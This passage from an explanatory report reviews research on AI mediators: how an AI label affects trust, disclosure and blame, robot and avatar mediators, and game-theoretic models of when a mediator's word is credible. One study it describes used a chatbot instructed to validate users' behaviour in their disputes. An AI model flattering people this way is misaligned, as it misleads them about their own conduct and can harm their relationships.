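AI can also prepare people to argue with each other directly. For *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), Li, Qian and colleagues had 391 groups of three Americans discuss policies such as police use of facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with an AI that asked neutral questions about what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others wrote answers to similar questions alone or watched an unrelated video. The AI took no part in the discussion itself.

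A language model then scored the discussions on a standard index that measures how well people give reasons, respect counterarguments and seek agreement. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, enough for about 62% of them to score above the typical video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had written alone. The benefit came almost entirely from groups whose members disagreed.

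Writing alone left people with more extreme views than watching the video, while the AI conversations slightly increased empathy for the other side. Bergen and Kraus's finding therefore looks less like a fixed flaw of AI preparation. An AI whose instructions stress questions and opposing views can loosen positions, at least on public policy, where people aren't arguing over their own deposit. But Li and colleagues didn't use human interviewers, so their study can't show whether a person would have done better.

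### The missing test against professionals in live disputes

No experiment here put an AI up against professional mediators in a live dispute between two people.

| Test | Human mediators | Did people know about the AI? | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale and Gratch | Novices recruited online | Only afterwards | Impasses, points, emotion in messages |
| Hale and colleagues | Novices recruited online | Raters did not know which was which | Raters' preferences |
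| Bergen and Kraus | Professionals | The AI told them only if asked | Trust and confidence |
| Tan and colleagues | Co-authors with no mediation experience | Raters did not know which was which | Raters' preferences |
| Tessler and colleagues | Group members with brief training | Yes | Preferences and changes of view |

Larger live experiments have not compared AI facilitators with human ones. Liu and colleagues had 154 groups hold 462 conversations, but their "expert" facilitator was an AI following instructions written by experts. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) compared an AI facilitator with none in groups choosing which charity to fund. Average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without the AI, and people felt about equally heard.

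Comparing AI mediators with novices is useful for small disputes. For a claim of $1,800, the realistic alternative to an AI may be a volunteer, a friend or nobody, and an AI that does better than those could be worth having even if a professional would do better still. The comparison misleads when people apply it to custody or workplace cases, where a trained mediator is usually available. Several of these tests also used models that are now old, including GPT-4o and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Today's models would probably write better messages, but that would not show whether people confide in them.

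In a fair test, both sides would know who or what was mediating and have something real to lose. Researchers would record what the two sides disclosed as well as whether they settled. The test would also need many professional mediators, because mediators differ from one another and a trial with three could show only how the AI compared with those three.

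## Does trust fall when people know the mediator is an AI?

Hale and Gratch told sellers only after the dispute that their mediator had been an AI. A real service could hardly do that, because many people would consider it misrepresenting a material fact. Some researchers test how knowing that a mediator is an AI affects trust by keeping the words the same and changing only whether they are labeled as coming from an AI.

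### Judging an AI mediator from the outside

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, asked a representative sample of 1,850 Germans about organised discussions of public policy. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, such as summarising opinions or spotting disruptive behaviour. The researchers randomly assigned three tasks to an AI and three to a human. People were less willing to join a discussion when an AI did the task, by about 0.15 standard deviations. They also expected the discussion to be worse, by about 0.22 standard deviations on a score that included agreement with "I trust this process".

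The small average penalties came from people who did not see large benefits in AI. Those who did were at least as willing to join a discussion led by an AI as one led by a human. Using AI often at work or at home made little difference. For people whose experience was one standard deviation above average, the gap in willingness was only about a sixth smaller than average, and they did not expect a better discussion.

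Even a minority of sceptics can matter in voluntary mediation, because both sides have to agree to it. If one person in five refused an AI mediator, and the two sides' attitudes were unrelated, at least one side would refuse in 36% of disputes (1 − 0.8²).

*AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, a preregistered study with Mirta Galesic and Joshua Becker, came closer to mediation. The researchers used a language model to write heated online arguments and ended each with a message from a facilitator, who tries to redirect a quarrel instead of deleting posts. The message was the same whether it was labeled AI or human. The AI label lowered ratings of both warmth and competence, even though people often think of machines as cold but capable. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, it reduced perceived benevolence and ability.

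Participants who had already encountered the AI facilitator were much less averse to it than those who had not. But all of them were reading about disputes between fictional people, so none had a secret to protect or a settlement to sign.

### After people have used one

*Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (Park, 2026) describes an experiment on mediation attached to a court case, with 1,000 people in South Korea. A chatbot could run the mediation, and an AI could draft the settlement proposal. Participants were clearly sceptical at first, but much less so after they had gone through the process and read the proposal. They also judged AI-drafted plans significantly fairer and more accurate than human-drafted ones. If the drafts differed in wording, some of the higher ratings may reflect the text rather than its supposed author.

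Higher ratings did not clearly produce more agreement. According to ALSA's *Mediating under the Shadow of AI* (2025), a conference summary of the same study, neither the chatbot nor the AI-drafted plans significantly changed people's willingness to accept the plan or their satisfaction with the process. The 2026 summary adds that perceived fairness and accuracy "fully mediated" acceptance, a statistical term meaning that any effect of AI drafting on acceptance came through those perceptions.

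The two statements can both be true, because an effect that works through a chain of causes shrinks at each step. Suppose AI drafting raises perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of fairness raises acceptance by 0.3 standard deviations. AI drafting then raises acceptance by only 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment with 500 people reading each kind of draft would miss an effect that small about seven times in ten.

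The AI label also made little difference in live group discussions. In *LLM-based bot broadens the range of arguments in online discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025), groups of four or five people chatted for ten minutes about using AI in healthcare. After two, five and eight minutes, a bot called Alex raised an argument the group had missed. In the second of two experiments, with 2,611 people, Alex appeared as a participant or a moderator, with or without "AI" beside the name.

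The main outcome was the number of different arguments people made, which averaged 15.4 in groups without the bot, 17.4 in groups with a "moderator" and 16.6 in groups with an "AI moderator". The gap between the two moderators could easily be due to chance (p = .57). People in moderated groups thought the discussion represented fewer points of view, by about 0.19 standard deviations, whether or not the moderator was labeled an AI. The interruptions probably caused the drop.

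This result is weaker evidence about trust than it may look, because people can take up a suggestion without trusting whoever made it. The unlabelled Alex also opened every message with "Have you considered", so people may have taken it for a bot, which would hide some of the label's effect.

Contact does not always remove suspicion, either. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, people discussed such beliefs live with a language model that was labeled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label rated their partner 0.52 standard deviations less neutral and 0.26 standard deviations more threatening to their freedom. This chatbot was trying to change people's minds, though, and they may suspect that a machine that contradicts them serves whoever programmed it. A mediator takes no side, but a party who dislikes its proposal may develop the same suspicion.

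*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) is the only one of these experiments that recruited people because they had been in a dispute of their own. Its 2,800 participants talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, one read that the chatbot was an AI and not human, one read a warning about sycophancy, and one read that warning with a description of the harm sycophancy can do. The labels changed how people perceived the chatbot, but not its influence on how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Many people without a banner probably guessed that they were talking to an AI, so the plain label may have told them little.

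Bystanders and people imagining an AI mediator therefore rate it lower, while people who have used one give it mixed ratings and follow it about as much as they would without the label. An AI label did lower players' earnings in Godazgar and colleagues' bargaining game, but there the "AI" was competing for the money. The label may reduce trust most before a mediation starts, when people are deciding whether to take part and know little else about the mediator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch defend their survey on similar grounds, arguing that most people invited to an AI-run discussion will never have tried one.

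None of these experiments gave two people with a live dispute mediators who differed only in whether they were labeled human or AI. Students in Bergen and Kraus's experiment gained about as much trust in the AI as in the professionals, but the AI said it was an AI only if asked.

### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm, even a good one. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. After seeing mistakes, they lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo,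 Bos and Lehmann, 2019) helped reconcile these findings by reporting that people trust algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective.

Some of a mediator's tasks, such as calming Dana down and working out why she is upset, seem subjective, while others, such as estimating what a court would deduct for a scratched floor, seem closer to calculation. The evidence roughly follows this division. People rated an AI facilitator as less warm and less competent when it stepped into a quarrel, but Park's participants preferred AI-drafted settlement plans.

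Disappointing decisions may also be easier to accept from a machine. The experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* compared decisions by an AI and by a person. People thought an unfavourable decision was fairer if it came from the AI, but when the decision favoured them, the source made no difference. They saw the AI as more objective, which helped explain the difference in perceived fairness.

Almost every settlement goes partly against both sides. A proposal of $1,300 gives Dana $500 less than she asked for and costs Reyes $1,300 more than he offered. If the finding carries over to mediation, an AI label would help most when the mediator proposes a figure. But Dana can reject a proposal, and people may respond differently when they have that choice.

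Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's respondents accepted an AI fact-checker about as readily as a human one, but they disliked AI summarising opinions or organising arguments, which experts see as two of its strengths. Perhaps people realise that whoever writes the summary decides whose views count. An AI mediator that tells Dana what Reyes said is also summarising, so the same dislike could affect whether she believes it.

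Dietvorst and colleagues' result also suggests that scepticism fades, as it did in Park's study, only if the mediator does well. If an AI confused Reyes's $700 repair estimate with the amount he was offering, Dana might give up on it sooner than on a person who made the same mistake.

### Confiding when nobody is watching

People might find it easier to confide in a mediator they believe is an AI. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Lucas, Gratch and colleagues had an animated on-screen interviewer ask people health-screening questions. They told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer and others that a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported that they were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves and tried less to make a good impression. They also showed sadness more intensely, and observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

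Later research supports this most clearly where people fear embarrassment. Jin, Walker and Reczek (2024), in *Avoiding Embarrassment Online*, found that shoppers worried about how they would look responded better to an openly identified chatbot than to a human agent. The benefit of confiding may not depend on whether people think their partner is an AI. Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) had people talk about their feelings to a person, whom some believed to be a chatbot. Opening up had equivalent effects whichever they believed.

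People in mediation also fear that what they disclose will be used against them, and an AI mediator does not obviously relieve that fear. Dana hides the lowest sum she would accept out of caution, not shame, because Reyes could exploit it whether a person or a program leaked it. A worker describing harassment or a parent admitting to drinking may therefore tell an AI mediator more than someone protecting a bargaining position would.

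The advantage also depends on people believing that no human will see what they say. People who know that an AI will report to a human mediator, as Bergen and Kraus's AI did, have less reason to speak freely, though human supervision may reassure them in other ways.

### Who gets the blame

Mediators sometimes help parties make concessions by taking the blame for them. A negotiator can tell angry colleagues that the mediator insisted. Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, suggest that a machine can also take the blame. Madeleine Elish coined the term for people, such as pilots, who are blamed when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Hohenstein and Jung found instead that a machine absorbed blame that would otherwise have fallen on a person.

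Participants in one study exchanged messages with an anonymous partner who secretly worked for the researchers and steered the conversation to either agreement or disagreement. Some used an ordinary messaging app, and others used Google Allo, which suggested short replies that they could send with a tap. People with the suggested replies trusted their partner more. When the conversation failed, they assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and less to the partner.

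If this holds for mediation, Dana may come away from a failed session angry at the software instead of at Reyes. That could help separating parents, who have to keep dealing with each other. But the mediator would lose trust that it needs for the next session, and a party who had behaved badly could escape blame. Allo only suggested replies, and people may judge a mediator that writes its own messages differently. In the public-goods game run by Mutzner and colleagues, most participants who thought they had an AI teammate said they would not blame it for failures. But they were answering a hypothetical question about a group game and had not just been through a failed conversation.

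When people shift blame from a sender to an AI, they may also give the sender less credit. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) asked people to judge the senders of messages that contained bragging, thanks, an apology or blame. When a label said that AI had helped write the message, readers thought the message revealed less about the sender's moral character. They also rated the sender's competence at 4.09 on average, compared with 4.70 without the label. If an AI mediator rewrites Reyes's apology, Dana may find it better worded but have less idea whether he is sorry.

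### Does the trust rest on a mistake?

The AI label helps with disappointing decisions because people think machines are objective. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg objected to relying on that belief in a May 2025 letter to *Science* about the Habermas Machine. MINT's *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025) summarises their argument that people may trust such a system because they misunderstand its design choices, such as how it ranks statements and how its makers tuned the model. In *What if everybody argued at the same time?*, Pearce quotes their point that different voting procedures can turn the same opinions into very different group choices.

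For example, suppose five people rank four draft statements. Two of them put A first and B second. The other three all put A last. One of these three puts B first, one puts C first and one puts D first, and the two who prefer C or D put B second. If the system counts first choices, A wins with two votes. If it compares the statements in pairs, B wins, beating A by three votes to two and C and D by four to one each. The two rules pick different winners from the same rankings, and neither rule is a mistake.

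A mediator's proposal depends on similar choices. Suppose Dana and Reyes have each told the mediator their limits, $1,000 and $1,300. A program that splits the difference would propose $1,150, while one that subtracts the $700 repair estimate from the $1,800 deposit would propose $1,100. Either figure could look neutral, even though someone chose the rule that produced it.

Human mediators also make choices that parties don't see, so hidden judgment alone can't disqualify a machine. But one software setting can affect every dispute the software handles, while the leanings of many human mediators may partly cancel out. Cohen and Kugelberg's objection also matters only if people mistakenly believe that machines are neutral. Many apparently don't, since people who argued about health conspiracies with a chatbot labelled as AI found it less neutral than those who thought it was human. Within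 the labelled group, though, people who saw machines as objective also tended to see this chatbot as neutral (a correlation of 0.51), and they changed their beliefs more.

Explaining the rule to the parties would be an obvious remedy, and Park's experiment suggests that it need not make them less cooperative. When a chatbot ran the mediation, general explanations of how the system worked made participants more willing to accept a proposal and made the proposal seem more accurate. Explanations specific to the case backfired when a person had written the proposal, perhaps because they read like one person's argument for a side. But an explanation can raise acceptance without anyone checking whether the rule is good, so acceptance alone doesn't show that the explanation has corrected the mistake.

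### Neutral, but easy to ignore

The qualities that make an AI seem neutral may also make it easier to dismiss. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication*, Cheng, Chung and colleagues (2026) describe Spritz, a chatbot they built to monitor a group chat for signs of tension. When it detects tension, it pauses the discussion, asks each member privately for their view and then posts an anonymous summary to the group. Twelve university students in Taiwan, in teams of three, used it for 15 minutes while dividing ten points among competing parts of a project. They then spent half an hour discussing what such a tool should do.

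The students saw Spritz as a neutral listener because it had no stake in any of their fields. One thought people would give way more easily if the AI offered some emotional support before asking them to, since conceding to it would feel less like losing to a teammate. But when the students imagined it giving advice and challenging the group, its lack of a stake became a weakness. One student said that an AI "does not have the ability to take responsibility for what it says" and so should not count as a member of the team. Another expected that a deadlocked group could dismiss its judgment by saying the AI didn't understand the situation.

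These are the opinions of 12 people after a scripted disagreement, in a study meant to generate ideas. Vuk and colleagues' much larger experiment hints in the same direction. Without an AI label, the bot drew more arguments from people as a "moderator" than as an ordinary participant, by 0.24 standard deviations. With the label, the advantage was 0.08 and could have been due to chance. The title of moderator may matter less when people know a machine holds it, but the experiment did not establish that the two advantages differ.

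If so, an AI mediator would be weakest at an impasse, when a facilitative mediator has run out of questions and the parties need a push from someone they take seriously. A human mediator who uses AI could supply the missing authority. Choi, in *Using AI in My Disputes?*, interviewed 12 potential mediation clients and surveyed 152 people about this arrangement. Their acceptance depended on the task, how well they expected AI to do it, and whether they trusted the mediator to use it responsibly. They were more comfortable with AI in preparation than in the session.

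## Does a face, a voice or a robot body help?

Groups that find a chatbot easy to dismiss might take it more seriously if it had a face, a voice or a body. But people may respond to a robot mediator because it is physically there, because they have never met one before, or because a person is controlling it. Only the first would be a lasting benefit of the body itself.

### A robot with a person behind it

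Druckman, Adrian and colleagues (2021), in *Who is Best at Mediating a Social Conflict?*, compared three ways of delivering the same mediation. They recruited 286 people in Denmark and paired men with women to negotiate for Peter and Sarah, who had to split a technology company they owned together. Peter wanted to work on Alzheimer's disease and Sarah on diabetes. The pairs had to divide staff, equipment, a building and liabilities, and decide who got a patent that they could not split. Each side privately knew of an investor who might buy the patent, but not that the other side had been talking to the same investor. Selling the patent would remove the hardest issue, but only if someone suggested it.

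After 15 minutes, the researchers assigned pairs who had not reached an agreement to one of four conditions. In the control group, the negotiators took a five-minute break. In the other three, each negotiator spent 25 minutes alone with a mediator while the other waited. Everyone then negotiated for up to 30 more minutes.

The advice came from VienNA, a rule-based program with no language model. Negotiators answered questions about the issues and about how far they had moved from their opening positions. VienNA used the answers to calculate how flexible they were and to forecast an outcome, such as a fair deal or no deal. It then looked for the source of the impasse and chose advice to match. If the issues were too complex, it suggested breaking them into parts. If no compromise seemed possible, it suggested trading one issue against another.

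Some negotiators used VienNA on a screen. Others got the same advice from a human mediator or from the Telenoid, a small humanoid robot whose face and body give few clues to age or sex. An operator in the next room saw, heard and spoke through the robot and controlled its limited movements. The Telenoid was therefore a human mediator in a robot's body, so we can learn little from its results about how people would respond to an autonomous machine.

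| Mediator | Effect on agreements, against no mediator | Significantly more joint-gain deals than no mediator? | Satisfaction with the result (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with human operator | 0.41 | Yes | 5.11 |
| Screen | 0.30 | No | 4.82 |
| Human | 0.17 | No | 4.55 |
| None | – | – | 3.92 |

The effect sizes for agreements are correlations, and researchers usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. Mediated negotiators had much more time to think between rounds than the control group, which may explain some of the benefit of having any mediator.

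The robot's lead over the other mediators is uncertain. It did not produce significantly more agreements than the screen. Druckman and colleagues report that it produced significantly more than the humans (p = .032), but that figure fits a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction only. Because they had predicted no difference between robot and human, a two-sided test would have been more suitable, and its p-value would be about .06.

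The robot's advantage in joint gains depends partly on how the researchers counted. They classed 25 deals as joint-gain deals, 15 of them from the robot groups, but in ten of those 15 the negotiators had invented terms outside the options in their instructions. One invented deal kept the company together, with five years on Peter's project followed by five on Sarah's, although the case had presented a split as the only way out. Of the 13 joint-gain deals that stayed within the options, five came from the robot groups, which made up about a third of the sample, so the robot had little or no advantage there. Mediators often hope that the parties in a real dispute will invent terms, but in a role-play it is easy to promise ten years of cooperation because nobody will have to deliver it.

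### Why might the robot have done better?

Druckman and colleagues suggest that the robot worked because it was new, and that the odd encounter prompted people to think more widely. Of the agreements that went outside the given options, 50% came from the robot groups, 29% from the human groups, 15% from the screen groups and 5% from the control group. The robot and human groups had equal numbers of people, each about twice as many as the screen groups or the control group.

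The researchers did not measure creativity separately, and they had yet to analyse what the negotiators said after meeting the robot. They proposed testing the idea by having human mediators encourage the same kind of thinking. If novelty is the cause, the robot's success had little to do with trust and would fade as people got used to robots. That might happen slowly in mediation, because most people rarely go through it. A robot that a court used every day could still be new to Dana and Reyes.

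The research project chose the Telenoid partly because a robot without an obvious sex, age or ethnicity might seem more neutral, but negotiators did not think it led to fairer agreements than the other mediators did. They, and especially the women among them, also rated male operators more favourably than female ones on several questions. The operator's voice revealed their sex, even if the robot's body hid it.

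Negotiators answered the questions after the talks, and the robot groups were more satisfied at least partly because they reached more and better deals. Their higher satisfaction is therefore not independent evidence that they trusted the robot.

Skoryk's (2020) thesis from the same project, *Technology acceptance of different forms of mediation support in a negotiation experiment*, measured trust more directly, analysing 204 participants in the same four conditions. The robot groups did best on agreements, but participants trusted the screen most. Druckman and colleagues found that negotiators credited the robot and human mediators with increasing their trust in the other party more than the screen did, though the difference narrowly missed significance. The two results are compatible because a negotiator can trust a program without coming to trust the other party more.

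In *Shaking Hands and Cooperation in Tele-present Human-Robot Negotiation*, Bevan and Stanton Fraser (2015) had one negotiator take part through Nao, a small humanoid robot. Pairs cooperated more when they shook hands beforehand, but the handshake did not change how trustworthy they thought each other or how much they admitted to misleading each other.

### The same advice on a screen

Druckman's group had already found that advice from a program without a body can work. In a 2004 experiment, people played two countries in a conflict like the one before the 2003 Iraq war. Negotiators who each consulted an earlier version of the program on their own reached as many agreements as those with a human mediator who followed a script, though fewer of their deals had joint gains. Negotiators who used the program together on one computer reached more agreements than either other group. Negotiators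 still rated the human mediator as more helpful than the program.

The joint sessions suggest that the parties' presence may matter more than the mediator's. Two people at one keyboard have to discuss each question before they answer it, and that conversation could explain much of the result.

Results for mediation on a screen are mixed, however. In *Resolving impasses in e-negotiation*, Druckman, Mitterhofer and colleagues (2014) studied people who negotiated online at different times. Access to VienNA did not lead to more agreements overall, though the agreements involved larger concessions. Only advice about fairness increased the number of agreements. The study had no human mediator for comparison, so it can't show whether a person would have done better.

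### What the body does

A study of children and a robot helps to separate the effect of having a body from the effect of using it to mediate. In *Stop. I See a Conflict Happening* (Shen, Slovak and Jung, 2018), 32 pairs of children aged three to six played for 50 minutes with Keepon, a small social robot. The robot ran every session and told the children when to change activities. In one group, it also pointed out when a quarrel over a toy was starting and suggested ways to resolve it. Those children were more likely to settle their quarrels constructively.

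Every child had the same robot, so the improvement came from what it said and did. Shen and colleagues concluded that its main function was to flag the start of a conflict, which a teacher or a loudspeaker could also do. DigiKey's *Cute Little Robot Helps Children Argue Better* reports that two people controlled everything Keepon said and did, so people supplied the judgment, as in the Telenoid experiment.

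A robot that does nothing seems to have little effect. Pettinati and Arkin (2019) found that an unengaged robot barely influenced people nearby who were in conflict and in an unequal relationship. PsyPost's *New study shows that a robot's feedback can shape human relationships* describes experiments in which a robot agreed or disagreed with two people making a decision together. Its opinions did affect how close they felt to each other, but not how they combined their ideas. A mediator could therefore damage the parties' relationship even when they ignore its advice.

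People also responded better to a robot in the same room than to the same robot on a screen, according to *The benefit of being physically present*, Li's (2015) review of 33 experiments. On a screen, they responded in much the same way to a physical robot and an animated character. Li concluded that the robot's presence mattered, rather than its having a physical body. Most AI mediators work with people remotely, which limits what a robot could add. Showing one on a video call would probably work no better than showing an animated face.

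*A Meta-Analysis on the Effectiveness of Anthropomorphism in Human-Robot Interaction* (Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, 2021) combined 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. People responded better overall to robots with human-like features, but the features did not improve how well people did their tasks.

### Faces and voices

A face on a screen may not hold people's attention once they start to argue. The University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school describes an experiment at a military academy in which an on-screen character called Chris helped three-person teams plan a mission that the researchers had designed to fail. The teams nodded, smiled and thanked Chris during the planning. After the mission failed and conflict arose, they engaged with Chris less and were less likely to listen to its input.

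The conflict may not have caused this. The teams' engagement fell as the exercise went on, so they may have lost interest. Chris had also worked on the failed plan, whereas a mediator normally has no part in what went wrong. No team had a human in the same role for comparison, and people in a heated argument may ignore anyone who interrupts. Some participants said they saw the character as neutral, though.

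Chris's decline fits a pattern that Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley described in their 2020 review, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. Trust in robots tended to start low and grow with experience, while trust in on-screen characters and in software with no visible form tended to start high and fall. People may expect a lot from software at first and lose confidence as they see its mistakes. But the review compared studies of different machines doing different jobs, so form may not have caused the difference.

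Voice is easier to add than a face, and the four-channel game suggests that it could help. Groups that talked by phone earned about as much as groups that met, although they were hearing one another rather than a machine. Michelle Cohn, Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 Americans use a mock chatbot that either only displayed its answers or also spoke them. People saw the speaking version as more human and rated its information as more accurate.

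*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found less dramatic effects in a longer trial, which followed 981 people who used text or voice versions of ChatGPT for four weeks. Voice at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Neither experiment involved a dispute. A test for mediation would use the same language model with text, a voice, an animated face and a robot, without a human operator, and measure what the parties confided.

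A face could make people confide less. In *When the Interface Is a Face* (1996), Lee Sproull and colleagues found that people answering questions from a talking face on a computer presented themselves more favourably than people reading the same questions as text. Lucas and Gratch's health-screening experiment doesn't contradict this, because everyone in it saw the same animated face. A worker describing harassment might find it easiest to type to a mediator without a face.

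### Trust that the mediator has not earned

The main objection to human-like design is that it can raise trust without making the mediator more trustworthy. People trusted DeSteno's robot less when it made certain gestures, and a designer could just as easily choose gestures that inspire confidence.

Pan and Steed (2016), in *A Comparison of Avatar-, Video-, and Robot-Mediated Interaction on Users' Trust*, tested whether an adviser's form makes it harder to judge the adviser's ability. They gave 24 people a hard general-knowledge quiz and two advisers, only one of whom could be consulted on each question. The advisers appeared on video, as an animated character or as a life-size robot. One was an expert whose advice was right 93% of the time, and the other was right 36% of the time. Both were recordings of the same actor, made before and after she had learned the answers, and she looked more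 confident in the expert version.

People generally worked out whom to ask, and sent about 62% of their requests to the expert. But when the expert was the animated character, they did not clearly favour it over a worse adviser who appeared on video or as a robot. They trusted the robot and the video about equally. One participant reasoned that a "robot must be intelligent", and another kept consulting a robot that was usually wrong because it felt close. Only four people took part in each combination of form and expertise, so the experiment is better evidence that form can mislead people than of how often it does.

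A robot's physical presence can also make people more likely to follow a request that makes little sense. In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), people moved books with a humanoid robot, which at one point indicated that they should put some of them in a rubbish bin. They were more likely to do so when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on live video. They may have assumed that the researchers had a reason for the request. But a party in mediation could similarly assume that a settlement suggested by a court's robot had the court's approval, and accept it even if it was poor.

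Some researchers build these cues on purpose. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Trust and Teaming* (2023) describes two ways to increase trust in automated teammates. Earlier research mostly tried to help people understand the machine. The institute's own work, partly funded by the US Army Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA, adds rapport-building conversation and sympathetic listening. Understanding a mediator's limits would help Dana decide how much to rely on it, while rapport could make her rely on it more whether or not she should.

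Supporters of human-like design can reasonably reply that people also sometimes trust a machine too little. Pan and Steed's participants got worse advice when they passed over the animated expert, and a better-looking character might have prevented that mistake. A voice would help people who have difficulty reading or typing. Human mediators, too, use tone, posture and small talk to win trust, and people don't generally consider that deception.

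People do not fully control how they come across, so a human mediator's manner gives some evidence of character. An AI's manner gives almost none, because a company can put the same warm voice on a careful mediator and a careless one. If Dana tells an AI that she would accept $1,000, its face will look just as kind whether the software keeps the figure secret or passes it to Reyes.

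## When is a mediator's word worth believing?

Dana can't tell from a warm voice whether software is honest, but she can judge an AI mediator's reports by asking what it knows and what happens if she believes it. Political scientists who study war have worked on this problem for decades, and some conclude that a mediator who wants only a settlement deserves little belief.

### The mediator who only wants peace

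The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) that the usual advice to find an unbiased mediator can be wrong. He studied mediators who warn one side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession. A mediator loses nothing by giving such a warning, so economists call it cheap talk. It is informative only if the mediator would not have given it had the other side been bluffing.

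Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 1. If they fight, each wins with probability 0.5. Fighting costs A 0.1 and costs B either 0.1 or 0.4. Only B knows which, but A knows that the higher cost has a probability of 0.7. By fighting, a low-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and a high-cost B expects 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. A can therefore offer 0.4, which B always accepts, or 0.1, which only a high-cost B accepts. A itself expects 0.4 from a fight, so the two offers are worth:

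- Offer 0.4: 0.6 for certain
- Offer 0.1: (0.7 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.75

A gambles on the low offer, and they fight 30% of the time.

An honest mediator now joins, with information about B that is right 90% of the time. If A hears "low cost", the probability that B has a low cost rises from 30% to about 79%. The low offer is then worth only about 0.50, so A offers 0.4. If A hears "high cost", the low offer is worth about 0.88, and A makes it. They fight only when B has a low cost and the mediator is wrong, which happens 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.1).

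Whether the mediator is honest depends on what it wants.

| What the mediator wants | What it tells A | What A does | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only peace | Always "low cost" | Ignores it and offers 0.1 | 30% |
| The best deal for B | Always "low cost" | Ignores it and offers 0.1 | 30% |
| The best deal for A | What it believes | Offers 0.4 or 0.1, depending on the report | 3% |

A mediator that cares only about peace wants A to make the offer that B always accepts, so it says "low cost" whatever it has learned. A can work this out and ignores the message. A mediator that shares A's interests doesn't want A to give away 0.4 when 0.1 would do, so A can believe it when it says "low cost".

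A mild bias toward A is enough to make the mediator honest. When it thinks B has a high cost, telling A so raises A's expected share of the prize from 0.60 to 0.88 and brings a 4.5% chance of a fight. The mediator will accept that risk if it values winning the whole prize for A at least about a sixth as much as preventing a fight. In Kydd's full model, a mediator can also be too biased to be believed, because an extreme partisan would urge A to hold firm when A would rather concede.

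Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to warn Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Galtieri replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with the British and would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain would fight. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while NATO was bombing Serbia, and Russian officials told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously. Russia was friendly to Serbia, and Milosevic accepted NATO's terms. Two cases are too few to test a theory, and Kydd cites a rival account by Andrew Stigler, in which Russia no longer sided with Milosevic and the invasion threat mattered little.

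Haig's failure also suggests why credible mediators are rare. He could judge British intentions because he had worked with British officials for years, but the same work made him sympathetic to them.

Kydd's mediator also needs its own information about B. If it relies on what B tells it, B will claim to be ready to fight, and the mediator will only pass on the bluff. Fey and Ramsay found in 2010 that a mediator who only carries messages can't improve on direct talks when a party is hiding its own cost of fighting, as B is here.

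Kydd's argument depends most on the assumption that mediators will lie whenever it helps them get what they want. A human mediator may refuse to lie out of conscience or because professional rules forbid it, and a party who knows this has good reason to believe a neutral mediator. The model fits best when the parties can't tell whether the mediator would refuse to lie, as with Dana and a mediator she has never met.

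### When reputation can replace bias

A mediator also vouches for people. Dana may want to know whether Reyes will pay on Friday, as well as whether he would go to court. Kydd modelled this second job in *The Honest Broker* (2005), a draft of the article published as *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006). In his model, each side can keep its promise or cheat, and the mediator privately tells each one whether the other seems trustworthy.

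A mediator that wants only cooperation will vouch for everybody, so its word is again worthless. But taking a side doesn't help here, because the mediator has to convince both parties. If it favoured Reyes, it would assure Dana that he was reliable even when it expected him to cheat her. In a single case, the credible mediator is one that would rather see no deal than see either side cheat the other.

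The outcome changes if the mediator handles many cases. Kydd assumes that nobody rehires a mediator who has vouched for someone who then cheats. The prospect of future work can then keep a mediator honest if it is mildly biased or merely likes deals, but not if it is strongly biased. Judges at medieval trade fairs, who kept records of which merchants had honoured their contracts, had such a reputation to protect. Kydd contrasts them with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who stood to gain enormously from a settlement and was unlikely to mediate anything as important again.

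Reputation works only if people find out about lies. A merchant who cheats exposes whoever vouched for him, but an exaggerated warning can prevent its own discovery. If the mediator in the prize example says "low cost" when B's cost is high, A offers 0.4, B accepts, and A never learns that 0.1 would have been enough.

### Biased and neutral mediators in real wars

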